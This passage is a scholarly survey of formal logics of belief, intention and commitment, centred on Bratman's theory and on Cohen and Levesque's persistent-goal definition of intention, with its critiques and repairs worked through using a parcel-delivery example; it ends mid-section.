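# Formal logics of belief, intention, commitment and agency

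## What do these logics describe, and with what tools?

Logics of agency are formal languages for stating exactly what an agent believes, wants and intends, what it can do, and what it brings about. Philosophers and computer scientists built most of them from the late 1980s onward. An agent here is anything that acts on information in pursuit of aims, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Each language starts from propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if", and adds operators such as Bel ("the agent believes that"), Goal ("the agent has as a goal that") and Intend ("the agent intends that"), along with others for time, action and ability. A language with such operators is a modal logic, and one whose operators concern time is a temporal logic. A semantics defines when each formula is true, and so determines which statements about the agent follow from which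 others.

Everyday talk about intention leaves many questions open. Suppose Ann intends to get a parcel from a depot to the station before a train leaves, and she can drive there over a bridge that Ben can close to traffic. If she drives, knowing that this will burn petrol, does she also intend to burn petrol? If Ben closes the bridge, how sure must she be that no other way is left before she may give up? A programmer who wants a delivery robot to behave sensibly needs answers to such questions, and so does a philosopher with a theory of action. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque 1990) offers its principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action.

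The engineering problem was that deliberation takes time. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) describes planning programs that typically searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, assuming the world would not change while they searched. Decision theory weighed alternatives that it took as given. But the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the facts it started from no longer hold. *Individual and Collective Intentionality* (Herzig and Lorini 2009) sketches a naive agent that picks a desire, makes a plan for it and carries out the plan. Its desires may conflict or be unachievable, the world may change in the meantime, and it cannot replan at every moment, so it needs something more settled than a desire to guide it.

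### Bratman's theory of intention

The logics of intention started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account. He opposed the view that explains intention through desire and belief. On that view, if I raise my arm with the intention of hailing a cab, this means only that I want to hail one, believe that raising my arm will do it, and raise my arm because of that desire and belief. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman calls this a "glue theory" and notes that it is natural to extend it to intentions about the future, so that intending to fly home on Sunday is also a complex of desires and beliefs.

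Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts with intentions for the future. He points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that look equally attractive to them, then organise their later conduct around it, even though their desires and beliefs did not favour it over the others. Intentions must also meet a stricter standard than desires. I can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that I can't do both, without being irrational, but I am making a mistake if I *intend* both. Bratman's standard, which he calls strong consistency, is that it should be possible to carry out all of one's plans together in a world where one's beliefs are true.

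Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. First, agents have limited time to think at the moment of action, so it helps to let earlier deliberation shape later conduct. Second, agents need to coordinate with other people and with their own future selves. For example, someone can plan to meet a spouse's plane only if the spouse has settled on a flight.

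The flight example shows how an intention guides further reasoning. Once I intend to take the flight, I have to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Intentions also rule out options that conflict with them. I don't consider the afternoon limousine, because I plan to see an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab and a bus, and I compare them on speed, convenience and cost. My desires and beliefs still determine which I choose, but only among the options that fit my earlier plans. When the time comes to act, an intention normally controls what I do, whereas a desire only influences it.

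Plans can be useful while still incomplete. Bratman and colleagues argue that they should be incomplete, since nobody can foresee enough to make a detailed plan for the distant future worthwhile. An agent may decide to buy a book and leave open the route to the shop and the method of payment. Whether plans are consistent can depend on what they leave open. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but it need not conflict with a plan merely to buy the book, because the agent could pay by credit card. As time passes, the agent must fill in the means, at least as far as it believes necessary for the plan to succeed. Bratman calls this requirement means-end coherence.

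The last feature is stability, which the logicians worked hardest to capture. An agent who reopened every decision whenever news arrived would get no benefit from having decided. Suppose I have chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and at the box office I find that tickets cost more than I expected. I might switch to the concert if I thought it through again, but doing so takes time and effort, and may unsettle other plans I have built around the evening. Where these drawbacks outweigh the gain from switching, Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention that I would reasonably have dropped if I had reconsidered. People mostly don't calculate this but rely on habits about when to reconsider, which are reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. In the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, a "filter override" plays a similar part by listing the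 conditions under which an option that conflicts with current plans is considered anyway. The override must be sensitive enough to catch changes that matter, but not so sensitive that plans no longer save any thinking.

*BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), whose title refers to belief, desire and intention, condenses all this into a short list: an intention is a high-level plan, it triggers further planning, it carries a commitment, and the agent abandons it only on achieving it, on coming to believe it impossible, or on abandoning another intention that it served. The last condition is stricter than Bratman's account, in which an agent may have grounds to reconsider an intention that is still achievable, such as going to the theatre when the ticket is expensive. The paper's own example also fits the list poorly, because it treats an invitation to speak at a conference as a way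 of learning that a trip to Paris is impossible. A formal definition probably requires some simplification of this kind, but here the simplification is already present in the informal list, before any formulas are introduced.

Not all philosophers accept the theory. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends reducing intention to desire and belief, which Bratman rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a different worry, about where a plan gets its authority. The habit of sticking to plans is useful. If that usefulness counts as a reason for each act the habit produces, then a foolish decision creates a reason in its own favour. If it does not, the theory seems to recommend acting irrationally because doing so as a policy is useful. Bratman later answered that consistency and coherence also matter to governing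 oneself, apart from their usefulness, and that an agent can restore coherence by dropping the end as well as by adopting the means. Researchers who develop the logics mostly take the norms as given and study what follows from them.

### Possible worlds, belief and knowledge

Bratman wrote no formal semantics. The logicians supplied one using possible worlds, each of which is one complete way things could be. For now, suppose there are two worlds that differ only in the platform. In w1 the formula p1, "the train leaves from platform 1", is true; in w2, p2 is true instead. An accessibility relation links each world to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. Ann has heard nothing about the platform, so her relation links each world to both w1 and w2.

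The belief formula Bel φ is then defined as true at a world if φ is true at every world the agent's relation leads to from there. When there is more than one agent, a subscript shows whose belief it is, as in Bel_Ann. *Epistemic logics* (Herzig 2017), a set of slides that develops the idea from Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), gives the same clause for knowledge. Suppose w1 is the actual world. Bel(p1 ∨ p2), "Ann believes that the train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2", is true there because the disjunction holds at both accessible worlds, at w1 because of p1 and at w2 because of p2. Bel p1 is false at w1 because p1 is false at w2, which is accessible.

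The principles that belief obeys depend on the structure of the relation. The standard logic of belief is called KD45, after its axioms, and the standard logic of knowledge is called S5. The table below should be read with "believes" for KD45 and "knows" for S5.

| Axiom | In words | Condition on the relation | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | If Ann believes that p implies q, and believes p, then she believes q | none | both |
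| D | If Ann believes p, she does not also believe not-p | every world leads to at least one world | KD45; in S5 it follows from T |
| T | If Ann knows p, then p is true | every world leads to itself | S5 only |
| 4 | If Ann believes p, she believes that she believes it | if w leads to u and u to v, then w leads to v | both |
| 5 | If Ann does not believe p, she believes that she does not | if w leads to u and to v, then u leads to v | both |

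In both logics, the agent also knows or believes every logical truth, an idealisation called logical omniscience. Together, the S5 conditions divide the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart.

Axiom T separates S5 from KD45. Suppose the train will leave from platform 2, but an out-of-date notice has convinced Ann that it will leave from platform 1. Both w1 and w2 then lead only to w1. At w2, Bel p1 is true and p1 is false, yet every condition for KD45 still holds. S5 requires every world to lead to itself, which w2 does not, so Ann cannot know something false even though she can believe it.

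Several of the logics treat goals and intentions in the same way, adding a relation for each. For example, Goal φ is true when φ holds at every world compatible with the agent's goals. Most of the difficulties in these logics come from deciding how the relations should constrain one another.

### Time and action

A world in which nothing happens is of little use for describing plans. The simplest remedy is linear time, where each moment has one successor and a world is a single course of events. Four operators then describe what is to come. X p means that p holds at the next moment; F p, that p holds now or eventually; G p, that p holds now and always from now on; and p U q, that p holds until q does, where q must come at some point. (Rao and Georgeff, whose logic takes branching time as its basis, use a weaker "until" that allows p to go on forever.)

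In branching time, the past is fixed and the future is a tree. A history is one complete course of events through it. Two more operators range over histories. A means "on every possible future", and E means "on some possible future". Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, write "inevitable" for A and "optional" for E. In their examples, John may eventually visit London (E F p), Mary may always live in Australia (E G p), it is inevitable that the world will eventually end (A F p), and it is inevitable that one plus one will always be two (A G p).

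We can model Ann's errand as a tree by assuming that the train leaves after two steps. At each step Ann drives or waits, and at the same time Ben opens or closes the bridge. If she drives and he opens it, the parcel reaches the station and stays there. Otherwise it ends the step at the depot, because Ann turns back at a closed bridge. Nothing changes after the train leaves. The proposition s means "the parcel is at the station". Two steps with four combinations of choices each give sixteen histories. In seven of them, Ann drives and Ben opens the bridge during the same step at least once, so the parcel reaches the station. In the other nine it does not. At the start, then, E F s is true and A F s is false, because Ann may deliver the parcel but delivery is not inevitable. If both steps fail, A G ¬s becomes true, meaning that the parcel can no longer reach the station.

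Two possible worlds represent Ann's doubt about the platform. The choices to drive or wait, and to open or close the bridge, are branches within each world. Rao and Georgeff compare this with a decision tree, where arcs at a chance node correspond to different possible worlds and arcs at a decision node correspond to branches within one world. The tree of choices is the same in both of Ann's worlds, so Bel E F s is true, meaning she believes that there is a way to reach s whichever platform it turns out to be.

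Temporal operators describe what happens without mentioning who does what. Dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs, names the action in the operator. The formula [a]p means "after action a, p holds", however a turns out, and ⟨a⟩p means that a can be carried out with p true afterwards. At the start of the errand, ⟨drive⟩s is true and [drive]s is false, since the outcome depends on Ben. [wait]¬s is true, because the parcel does not move by itself. If an action cannot be carried out, [a]p is true for every p, because there is no outcome in which p fails. If the car had no petrol, [drive]s would be true but the parcel would stay where it is, so to express that an action *works*, one must add that it is possible.

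The same symbols have a different meaning over linear time. In Meyer and colleagues' reconstruction of Cohen and Levesque's logic, each world has at most one next world, so ⟨drive⟩s means that Ann is about to drive and that the parcel will then be at the station, not just that she has this option.

### Two questions for an algorithm

Model checking means deciding whether a given formula holds at a given point in a given model, such as whether E F s is true at the start of Ann's errand. A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model. "Ann believes p1, and p1 is false" is satisfiable in KD45, since it is true in the model of the out-of-date notice. With "knows" in place of "believes", the formula is unsatisfiable in S5. A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model, or equivalently, if its negation is unsatisfiable. An engineer with a finished design can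 use model checking to see whether it meets its specification. Someone still writing the specification first wants to know whether anything could meet it, which is a question of satisfiability and usually a harder problem.

Computer scientists grade this difficulty by complexity classes. P, PSPACE, EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME contain the problems that some algorithm solves within, respectively, polynomial time, polynomial memory, exponential time and doubly exponential time in the size of the input. An N in front, as in NP or NEXPTIME, requires only that an algorithm can check a correct proposed solution in that time. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. It is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance.

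### The logics and their starting points

Logics of intention divide over Bratman's claim that intention does not reduce to other attitudes. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action, which Meyer and colleagues find surprising given Bratman's arguments. Rao and Georgeff give intention its own accessibility relation. Other families of logics start with action and describe what agents can do or bring about before addressing what they intend.

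| Logic | What it takes as primitive | Picture of time |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque | belief, goals, events and time | linear: each world is one course of events |
| Rao and Georgeff | belief, goals and intention | branching: each world is a tree of futures |
| KARO (knowledge, abilities, results, opportunities) | knowledge, belief, wishes, ability, and the results of actions | steps from state to state, as in dynamic logic |
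| STIT ("seeing to it that") | the choices open to each agent at a moment | branching: each choice rules out some histories |
| Alternating-time temporal logic | what a coalition, any set of agents acting together, can guarantee | branching: the agents' joint moves determine the next state |
| Logics of knowing how | "the agent knows how to bring it about that p" | steps along a plan or strategy, often without temporal operators |

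## Can intention be defined from belief, goals and time?

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), argue that it can. They first presented the analysis in 1987. On their account an intention has two parts: the agent chooses among the futures it thinks may come about, and it keeps to that choice until certain conditions release it. They wanted the theory as groundwork for another one, about speech acts (what people do by speaking, such as making a request), according to *Cohen and Levesque - intention* (1994), a page from an online survey of agent theories. The page lists seven properties, following Bratman, that they required of any reasonable theory of intention:

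1. An intention poses a problem for the agent, who has to find a way to achieve it.
2. It filters out other intentions that conflict with it.
3. The agent keeps track of whether its attempts succeed, and is inclined to try again if they fail.
4. The agent believes that the intention is possible.
5. The agent does not believe that it will fail to bring the intention about.
6. Under certain circumstances, the agent believes that it will bring the intention about.
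7. The agent need not intend all the side effects that it expects.

### Worlds, events and chosen futures

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), a master's thesis that tries to repair the theory, restates the 1990 logic in detail. A possible world is a sequence of events, one for every integer, so it has a complete past and future and never branches. Formulas are true or false at a moment in a world. Happens a is true if the events that come next make up a, and Done a is true if the events that have just occurred make up a. a can be a single event or a sequence, with a; b meaning "a and then b". It can also contain a test, p?, which takes no time and occurs only if p is true. Later p stands for ¬p ∧ F p, "not now, but eventually".

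In Creel's restatement, each event has exactly one agent. The version by Meyer and colleagues allows several actions in the same step as long as they lead to the same next state. The example below follows the second version because Ann drives or waits while Ben opens or closes the bridge. The sixteen histories in Ann's tree become sixteen separate worlds. If Ann is unsure what will happen, she is unsure which of these worlds she is in.

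Bel is the standard KD45 belief operator over such worlds. Goal has its own accessibility relation. At least one world must be compatible with the agent's goals, and every such world must also be compatible with the agent's beliefs. Ann therefore chooses some of the futures that she thinks may be the real one, so she cannot have as a goal anything she believes to be false.

The first constraint makes Bel p imply Goal p, because anything that holds in all of Ann's belief worlds also holds in all the worlds she chooses from among them. If Ann believes that it is raining, she therefore has the "goal" that it is raining. The word is misleading here, and Meyer and colleagues write of "realistic preference" instead. The formula means only that it is raining in every future she is prepared to choose. She can still have the goal that the rain stops later.

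Three further assumptions concern what agents know about their own actions:

- An agent believes that it has just done a basic action exactly when it has.
- If the agent believes that it is about to do something and that p will then be true, it also believes that it will then realise that p is true.
- For each basic action of its own, the agent either believes that this action comes next or believes that it does not.

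Finally, for every p, the agent at some point no longer has the goal that p should come about later (F ¬Goal Later p). Creel says this is meant to exclude both endless striving and endless procrastination.

### Persistent goals

The first definition picks out goals to bring something about, as opposed to goals of keeping something as it is. An agent has an achievement goal that p if it believes p is false now and has the goal that p will be true later:

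AGoal p = Goal Later p ∧ Bel ¬p

Commitment comes in with the second definition. Before(q, r) means that if r ever becomes true, q has become true by then, either earlier or at the same moment. A persistent goal is an achievement goal that the agent will not drop until it believes that p is true or that p will never be true:

PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ Before(Bel p ∨ Bel G ¬p, ¬Goal Later p)

Meyer and colleagues express the same idea with "until", as AGoal p U (Bel p ∨ Bel G ¬p). Since "until" requires its second part to come true at some point, their formula rules out endless persistence without the separate assumption that the original needs.

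Rao and Georgeff describe an agent with only these two exits as fanatically committed. Making the goal relative to a reason q adds a third exit, since the agent may then also drop the goal once it believes that q is false. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who returns to the dormitory without a key and plans to climb the wall. Another student arrives and opens the door. Climbing the wall is still possible and has not happened, so a fanatically committed student would still have to climb it. If the goal was relative to being locked out, the student can drop it and walk in.

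The drawback is that q can be anything. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) objects that Cohen and Levesque do not analyse these other reasons further. Meyer and colleagues leave them out of their main definition and remark that such a general condition makes it hard to get beyond specific cases.

### Ann's errand

Suppose Ann is at the depot with two steps left before the train leaves. The third assumption about actions requires her to believe either that she will drive next or that she won't. Suppose she believes, correctly, that she will, and has no other expectations about what she or Ben will do. Eight of the sixteen worlds are then compatible with her beliefs. In four of them, Ben opens the bridge at the first step and the parcel reaches the station. In the other four he closes it, and the parcel arrives only in the one where she drives again and he opens the bridge at the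 second step. So s, "the parcel is at the station", comes true in five worlds. Ann adopts the goal Later s by choosing those five. Since she also believes ¬s, this is an achievement goal. Whether it is persistent depends on what leads her to drop it.

**She believes that she has succeeded.** Ben opens the bridge, and Ann sees the parcel at the station. She must now drop the goal, because Later s requires s to be false now and she can only choose among worlds in which s is true. The same holds if her belief is false. If a colleague wrongly tells her that another van has taken the parcel, and she believes it, she is released from the goal while the parcel is still at the depot.

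**She believes that success is out of reach.** Ben closes the bridge at the first step, and Ann turns back. According to the definition, she may give up only if she is completely sure that no other way is left. If she expects to drive again, Ben still opens the bridge in at least one world compatible with her beliefs, and this is enough to require her to keep the goal. The logic has no probabilities, so it makes no difference how unlikely she finds it. If Ben closes the bridge again, the train leaves, s is permanently false in every world she considers possible, and she must drop the goal.

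However, Ann can escape her commitment by predicting that she won't act. Suppose that after the first failure she believes she will wait. Then the parcel never reaches the station in any of her belief worlds, so she is free to give up, even though driving might have worked. This happens because, in a world with only one future, "impossible" can't mean more than "will never happen".

**Her reason lapses.** Suppose the goal was relative to the customer's wanting the parcel on this train, and the customer cancels after the first step. Ann may then drop the goal, even though one more attempt might succeed. This time she does not have to drop it, because s is still compatible with her beliefs.

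If Ann loses interest after the first closed bridge, with none of these conditions met, it follows that she never had a persistent goal, even when she set out. The operator Before describes what will actually happen, so whether Ann is committed now depends on what she does later. As Creel points out, an agent can therefore be wrong about its own commitments. Meyer and colleagues state that two extra constraints on the relations give agents correct beliefs about their persistent goals and intentions. These constraints work for goals and achievement goals, but they do not seem to be enough for persistent goals, because the future in Ann's belief worlds may differ from her real future, and she may keep the goal in one and drop it in the other.

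### Intending an action and intending a result

Cohen and Levesque define two kinds of intention, both as persistent goals with a special content. Intending an action a is

Intend₁ a = PGoal Done((Bel Happens a)?; a)

The agent is committed to having done a immediately after believing that it was about to do a. The simpler formula PGoal Done a would let accidents count. Suppose Ann intends to drive over the bridge, gets lost in fog and crosses it while thinking she is on the ring road. She has done the action, so on the simpler formula her commitment would be fulfilled. With the belief test, the crossing doesn't count, because just beforehand she did not believe that she was about to cross the bridge. (If she only wanted to get to the other side, she can still drop the intention, provided that she held it relative to that reason.)

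The test is part of what Ann is committed to, and she does not need to pass it yet. She can intend today to drive next week without believing that she is about to drive. If the action is a sequence, though, she has to believe when she starts it that the whole sequence will happen.

This is too demanding for someone who wants a result and has not worked out how to get it. The second definition covers intending that p be true:

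Intend₂ p = PGoal ∃e Done([Bel ∃e′ Happens(e′; p?) ∧ ¬Goal ¬Happens(e; p?)]?; e; p?)

In this formula e and e′ are sequences of the agent's own actions. The agent is committed to having brought about p by some sequence e, and two things must be true just before e begins. First, the agent believes that some sequence e′ it is about to perform will lead to p, though it need not know which sequence. Second, the agent's goals do not exclude the sequence e that in fact leads to p.

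The second condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose the bridge is open all day, and Ann plans to drive to the station for a ticket, return to the depot and then take the parcel over. She doesn't know that someone has put the parcel in her car, so her first drive delivers it. She believed that something she was about to do would deliver the parcel, so the first condition is met. But she also believed that the first drive would not deliver it. Everything she believes is true in all the worlds she has chosen, so her goals excluded a delivery by that drive, and the delivery does not count as carrying out her intention.

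The first condition makes Intend₂ stricter than it may look. On the errand with Ben, Ann sets out without knowing whether the bridge will be open. If she gets across, she will have delivered the parcel without believing beforehand that she would. If she cannot find out in advance, then no future she considers possible is one where she delivers the parcel in the way the definition requires. She can have a persistent goal that the parcel be at the station, but she cannot intend it. If Ben might phone before the second step to promise that the bridge will be open, she can intend it from the start.

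Meyer and colleagues replace this formula with a shorter one, in which the agent intends p if it has the persistent goal that p and

Bel F ∃a Happens(a; p?)

where a is an action of the agent's own. They explain this as the belief that the agent *can* achieve p by an action of its own. In linear time the formula is stronger than that, because it means that in every world compatible with Ann's beliefs she *will* do something that results in p. Three of her eight worlds end without a delivery, so on this definition she does not intend to deliver the parcel, and the mere chance of a call from Ben does not change that. She would need his promise first.

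*Intention as Commitment toward Time* identifies four steps in Cohen and Levesque's definition and states that none of the later BDI logics adopted the definition, since they took intention as primitive. That claim is slightly too broad, because Creel's repaired theory still defines intention, as do several variants that Meyer and colleagues describe.

### The dentist and other side effects

I can intend to go to the dentist, and believe that this will cause me pain, without intending to be in pain. The definitions have to allow for this, but the Goal operator alone does not. Suppose I have the goal p and believe that p implies q. Every world I choose is one of my belief worlds, so p and p → q are both true in all the worlds I choose. Then q is true in all of them too, which makes q one of my goals.

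With time added, two kinds of side effect become goals. The first is everything the agent believes will happen anyway. Ann is about to drive and knows that this burns petrol, so burning petrol is one of her goals whether or not the parcel arrives. The second is whatever she believes must accompany success. She does not believe that Ben will open the bridge, but he opens it at some point in all five of the worlds she has chosen, so his opening it is also one of her goals. In general, if an agent has the goal F p and believes G(p → q), it has the goal F q. The agent must believe that p → q will continue to hold, not just that it holds now, because p may come true later. If the agent also believes that q is currently false, q is an achievement goal.

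The persistence requirement is supposed to stop the process there. Suppose I have the persistent goal of getting a tooth filled, and for now all the futures I choose involve pain. When the dentist offers an anaesthetic, I come to believe that the filling need not hurt, and I choose futures without pain. I have then dropped the goal of being in pain without believing either that I have been in pain or that I never will be. I could not drop a persistent goal this way, so being in pain was never a persistent goal of mine. Similarly, if someone lends Ann an electric van, she stops choosing futures in which she burns petrol, and carries on with the parcel.

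The protection holds even if the belief never wavers. Creel's list of valid and invalid principles shows that an agent can have p as a persistent goal, believe at every moment that p always implies q, and still not have q as a persistent goal. If the dentist's practice closes and I decide that the tooth will never be filled, I drop both the filling and the pain as goals, although I can still imagine being in pain some day. Even when q follows logically from p, having p as a persistent goal does not guarantee having q as one. But if p and q are logically equivalent, meaning that they are true in exactly the same circumstances, a persistent goal for one is a persistent goal for the other.

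Other plausible inferences also fail. Ann can have the persistent goal that the parcel is at the station *and* she has her ticket, without having the ticket as a persistent goal, because she already has it. She can have persistent goals of being at the station and of being at home, but not of being at both at once. She can be committed to sending the parcel by train or by courier without being committed to either one.

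This shows that the agent does not have to intend the side effect, but not that the agent never does. Creel notes that the solution is imperfect, as Cohen and Levesque admit. Suppose no one offers me an anaesthetic. I expect pain until I am in pain, and only then does the goal lapse. I have kept it until I believed it achieved, so by the definition it was a persistent goal all along. On Meyer and colleagues' shorter definition, I also intended the pain if I believed that sitting through the treatment would bring it about. This seems wrong. Whether the pain is a side effect or an aim presumably depends on what I *would* do if I could have the filling without it, but the definition depends only on what I actually do.

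Another approach, which Meyer and colleagues attribute to Su and co-workers, changes the semantics of preference. The model contains a list of the propositions that the agent prefers instead of a set of chosen worlds. An agent can then prefer the filling without preferring the pain, and still cannot prefer anything it believes to be false. A serious drawback is that preferring "p and q" no longer implies preferring p.

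### When does a persistent goal come true?

The main theorem about persistent goals, called "From persistence to eventualities", states that F p is true if three conditions hold:

- The agent has the persistent goal that p.
- The agent is always competent about p, meaning that whenever it believes p, p is true.
- The agent will not come to believe that p will never be true before it drops the goal.

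The proof is short. No agent keeps a goal forever, so Ann will eventually drop hers. Since the goal is persistent, by then she must have believed either that the parcel was at the station or that it would never get there. The third condition rules out the second belief, so she believed that the parcel was at the station. Because she is competent about this, the parcel was there.

If Ben closes the bridge twice, Ann learns that the parcel has missed the train, so the third condition fails and the theorem does not apply. In a harder case, the parcel never arrives, Ann is never mistaken about where it is, and she never gives up hope. She would then have to keep the goal forever, which the logic excludes by assumption. The theorem therefore derives success from ruling out the worlds in which she would go on hoping in vain, rather than from anything she does. The computer scientist Munindar Singh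 later used this gap to construct a counterexample.

### How the seven properties come out

| Property | Does the theory secure it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Problem to solve | Partly. Ann cannot carry out Intend₂ s without at some point believing that a course of action will work, but no axiom makes her look for one. |
| 2. Filter | Yes. Goals must be consistent with one another and with belief, so while she has the goal F s she cannot adopt one that she believes would keep the parcel away for good. |
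| 3. Tracking and retrying | Partly. After a failure she keeps the goal if she still thinks success may come. It does not follow that she tries again. |
| 4. Believed possible | Yes. At least one of her belief worlds must contain success. |
| 5. No belief in failure | Yes, for the same reason. |
| 6. Belief in success | Yes, under the theorem's conditions. Agents believe every valid formula, so if Ann believes that the three conditions hold of her, she believes that the parcel will arrive. |
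| 7. Side effects | Mostly. She need not intend them, but may count as doing so if her beliefs and choices never change along the way. |

Properties 4 and 5 ought to be different, since a person can think that giving up smoking is possible and still be sure they won't do it. Over linear worlds the two become the same condition, for the same reason that Ann could release herself by expecting to wait.

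The theory is furthest from Bratman on the first property, since he thought the point of an intention was largely the planning it sets off. Meyer and colleagues note that the logic leaves out the refinement of intentions, which they consider central to his account. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an intention to go to Paris and a later intention to take the train there can both be persistent goals, the second relative to the first, but the logic does not explain how an agent gets from one to the other.

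## Is a persistent goal enough for an intention?

The best-known criticisms of Cohen and Levesque's theory come from Munindar Singh's *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992). One of them concerns the theorem that derives success from persistence. In an example that Creel quotes, Singh supposes that I have a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then chancellor of Germany, be on top of Mount Everest. If I am never wrong about whether he is there, and never come to believe that he won't get there, the theorem implies that he will get there, even if I don't try to bring it about and he doesn't know about my goal.

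The problem comes from the assumption that nobody keeps a goal forever, since the only way left for me to drop this one is to believe, correctly, that Kohl is on the summit. In a later book chapter, *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh comments that "fanaticism is no cure for incompetence". The chapter proves a different success theorem, for an agent that has a strategy for reaching p, knows how to carry it out, and acts on it. Someone who intends to swim across a river can fail by walking away from the bank, or by knowing only how to cross on a bridge. Because Ben can keep the bridge closed, the theorem doesn't guarantee Ann success, which seems right.

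### Repeated actions and simultaneous intentions

Cohen and Levesque claimed that anyone who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. Singh gave a counterexample with two worlds, w1 and w2. In both, w2 is the only world compatible with the agent's beliefs and its goals. In w2, the agent has just done a on purpose and is about to do a again, followed by b. It can intend the sequence a; b, which has not just happened. But it can't intend a, because a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false, and it believes it has just done a.

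So once Ann has driven up to a closed bridge and turned back, she can't intend to drive there again straight away, although a committed agent ought to try again. She would have to wait a step first, and by then the train would have left.

In Singh's other example, a cafeteria server has two orders, one for tea and one for coffee, and picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour. According to Intend₁, an agent carries out an intended sequence only if it believed at the start that it would do the whole sequence. The server didn't believe this about either drink when picking up the cup, so serving whichever one is poured does not carry out the intention. Creel points out that the server can still have both intentions, by expecting to serve another tea and another coffee later in the way Intend₁ requires. But it would be strange if the coffee the customer actually got didn't count as carrying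 out the intention to serve coffee.

### Commitment with expectation

Creel's repair separates being committed to a result from having a plan for it:

WeakIntend p = PGoal ∃a Done(a; p?)

StrongIntend p = WeakIntend p ∧ ∃e Bel Happens(e; p?)

An agent weakly intends p if it has the persistent goal of having itself done something that ends with p true. It strongly intends p if there is also a particular course of action that it believes it is about to carry out and believes will result in p.

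This solves the cafeteria problem. The server weakly intends to serve both drinks while picking up the cup, and strongly intends to serve coffee once the choice is made. However, an agent can again fulfil a weak intention by accident. In a story by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. Cohen and Levesque's Intend₂ does not count this as carrying out the intention, but Creel accepts that it fulfils the weak intention.

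For repeated actions, Creel makes an expected outcome part of what the agent intends. A lumberjack who chops twice intends a deeper cut the second time. Ann can intend to drive again if she intends a drive that gets her across, which her first drive didn't do. I think the idea is right, but the formula does not yet capture it. Creel represents an outcome as a set of worlds. A world is a whole course of events, so a given world belongs to the set at every moment or at none. If Ann's first drive lacked the outcome in some world, no later drive in that world can have it. Representing outcomes as sets of moments within worlds would fix this.

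To deal with Kohl, Creel no longer assumes that every goal ends. He assumes only that commitments to bring something about through one's own actions end, so I can go on hoping forever that he will reach the summit. To rule out endless deferral, Creel adds the assumption that if an agent weakly intends p, and later drops the goal without having decided that p is impossible, it must strongly intend p at some point. Success now has to come through an action that the agent expects to work.

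But the new assumption requires too much certainty. Suppose Ann sets out without knowing whether the bridge will be open, crosses it, and drops her goal because the parcel is at the station. She never believed that a particular drive was sure to deliver the parcel, so she never strongly intended the delivery. The assumption therefore excludes an ordinary errand. The amendment does remove the Kohl and cafeteria examples, and it removes the repeated-action example once the outcomes are corrected.

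### Aiming to know that the goal is achieved

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin raised a different objection in 2004. Meyer and colleagues illustrate it with a general who sends a message to another general. For now the sender believes that the message has not arrived, and expects that from the next moment on there will never be any way to tell whether it has. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, the sender can have the achievement goal that the message arrives. But if the expectation is correct, the sender will never believe either that the message has arrived or that it never will, and so can never drop the goal for either reason.

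Herzig and Longin conclude that an agent must aim at *believing* the goal achieved:

| | Cohen and Levesque | Herzig and Longin |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement goal that p | Goal F p ∧ Bel ¬p | Goal F Bel p ∧ ¬Bel p |
| In words | The agent wants p to come true and believes it is false now | The agent wants to come to believe p and does not believe it now |
| Can the general have the goal? | Yes | No |

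The second half of the definition changes too. If I can't remember whether I locked the front door, I can have the goal that it be locked. The original definition doesn't allow this, because it requires me to believe that the door is unlocked. Herzig and Lorini add that the original allows the goal "p is true and I don't believe it", for example that my friends are planning a party and I don't believe they are. I could never believe that I had achieved this goal, because I would have to believe that they are planning a party and also believe that I don't believe it.

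The argument shows that an agent needs some way to tell when to stop, but it is less clear that this belongs in the goal itself. People write wills to provide for their children, and don't expect to live to see whether this works. Another problem is that the new formula, Goal F Bel p, is true if the agent comes to believe p in every future it has chosen, even if p is false in all of them. A general who only wanted reassurance would then count as wanting the message to arrive. Replacing F Bel p with F(p ∧ Bel p) would solve the second problem, but it would still require people who write wills to have the goal of coming to believe that their children were provided for.

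Herzig and Lorini also show that persistence need not be part of the definition. They assume that an agent learns which event has happened and otherwise carries its beliefs and choices forward. An achievement goal then survives any event that the agent's chosen futures allowed for, unless the agent comes to believe that it has achieved the goal. Ann, for example, had chosen five futures, and in four of them Ben opens the bridge at the first step. When he closes it instead, only the fifth is left. In that future she drives again and gets across, so she still has the goal. Only an event that she had excluded from her choices would force her to revise it. This answers the complaint in Singh's chapter *Intentions* that Cohen and Levesque confuse what an intention is with a policy for revising it.

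### How much does the agent have to do?

Ann could also ask a courier to take the parcel. Her request doesn't put it at the station, since the courier does that. On Meyer and colleagues' short definition, she must believe that some action of her own will result directly in p, so asking for help doesn't count. The researchers Sadek and Bretier loosen the requirement:

Intend p = PGoal p ∧ Goal F ∃a Happens(a; F p)

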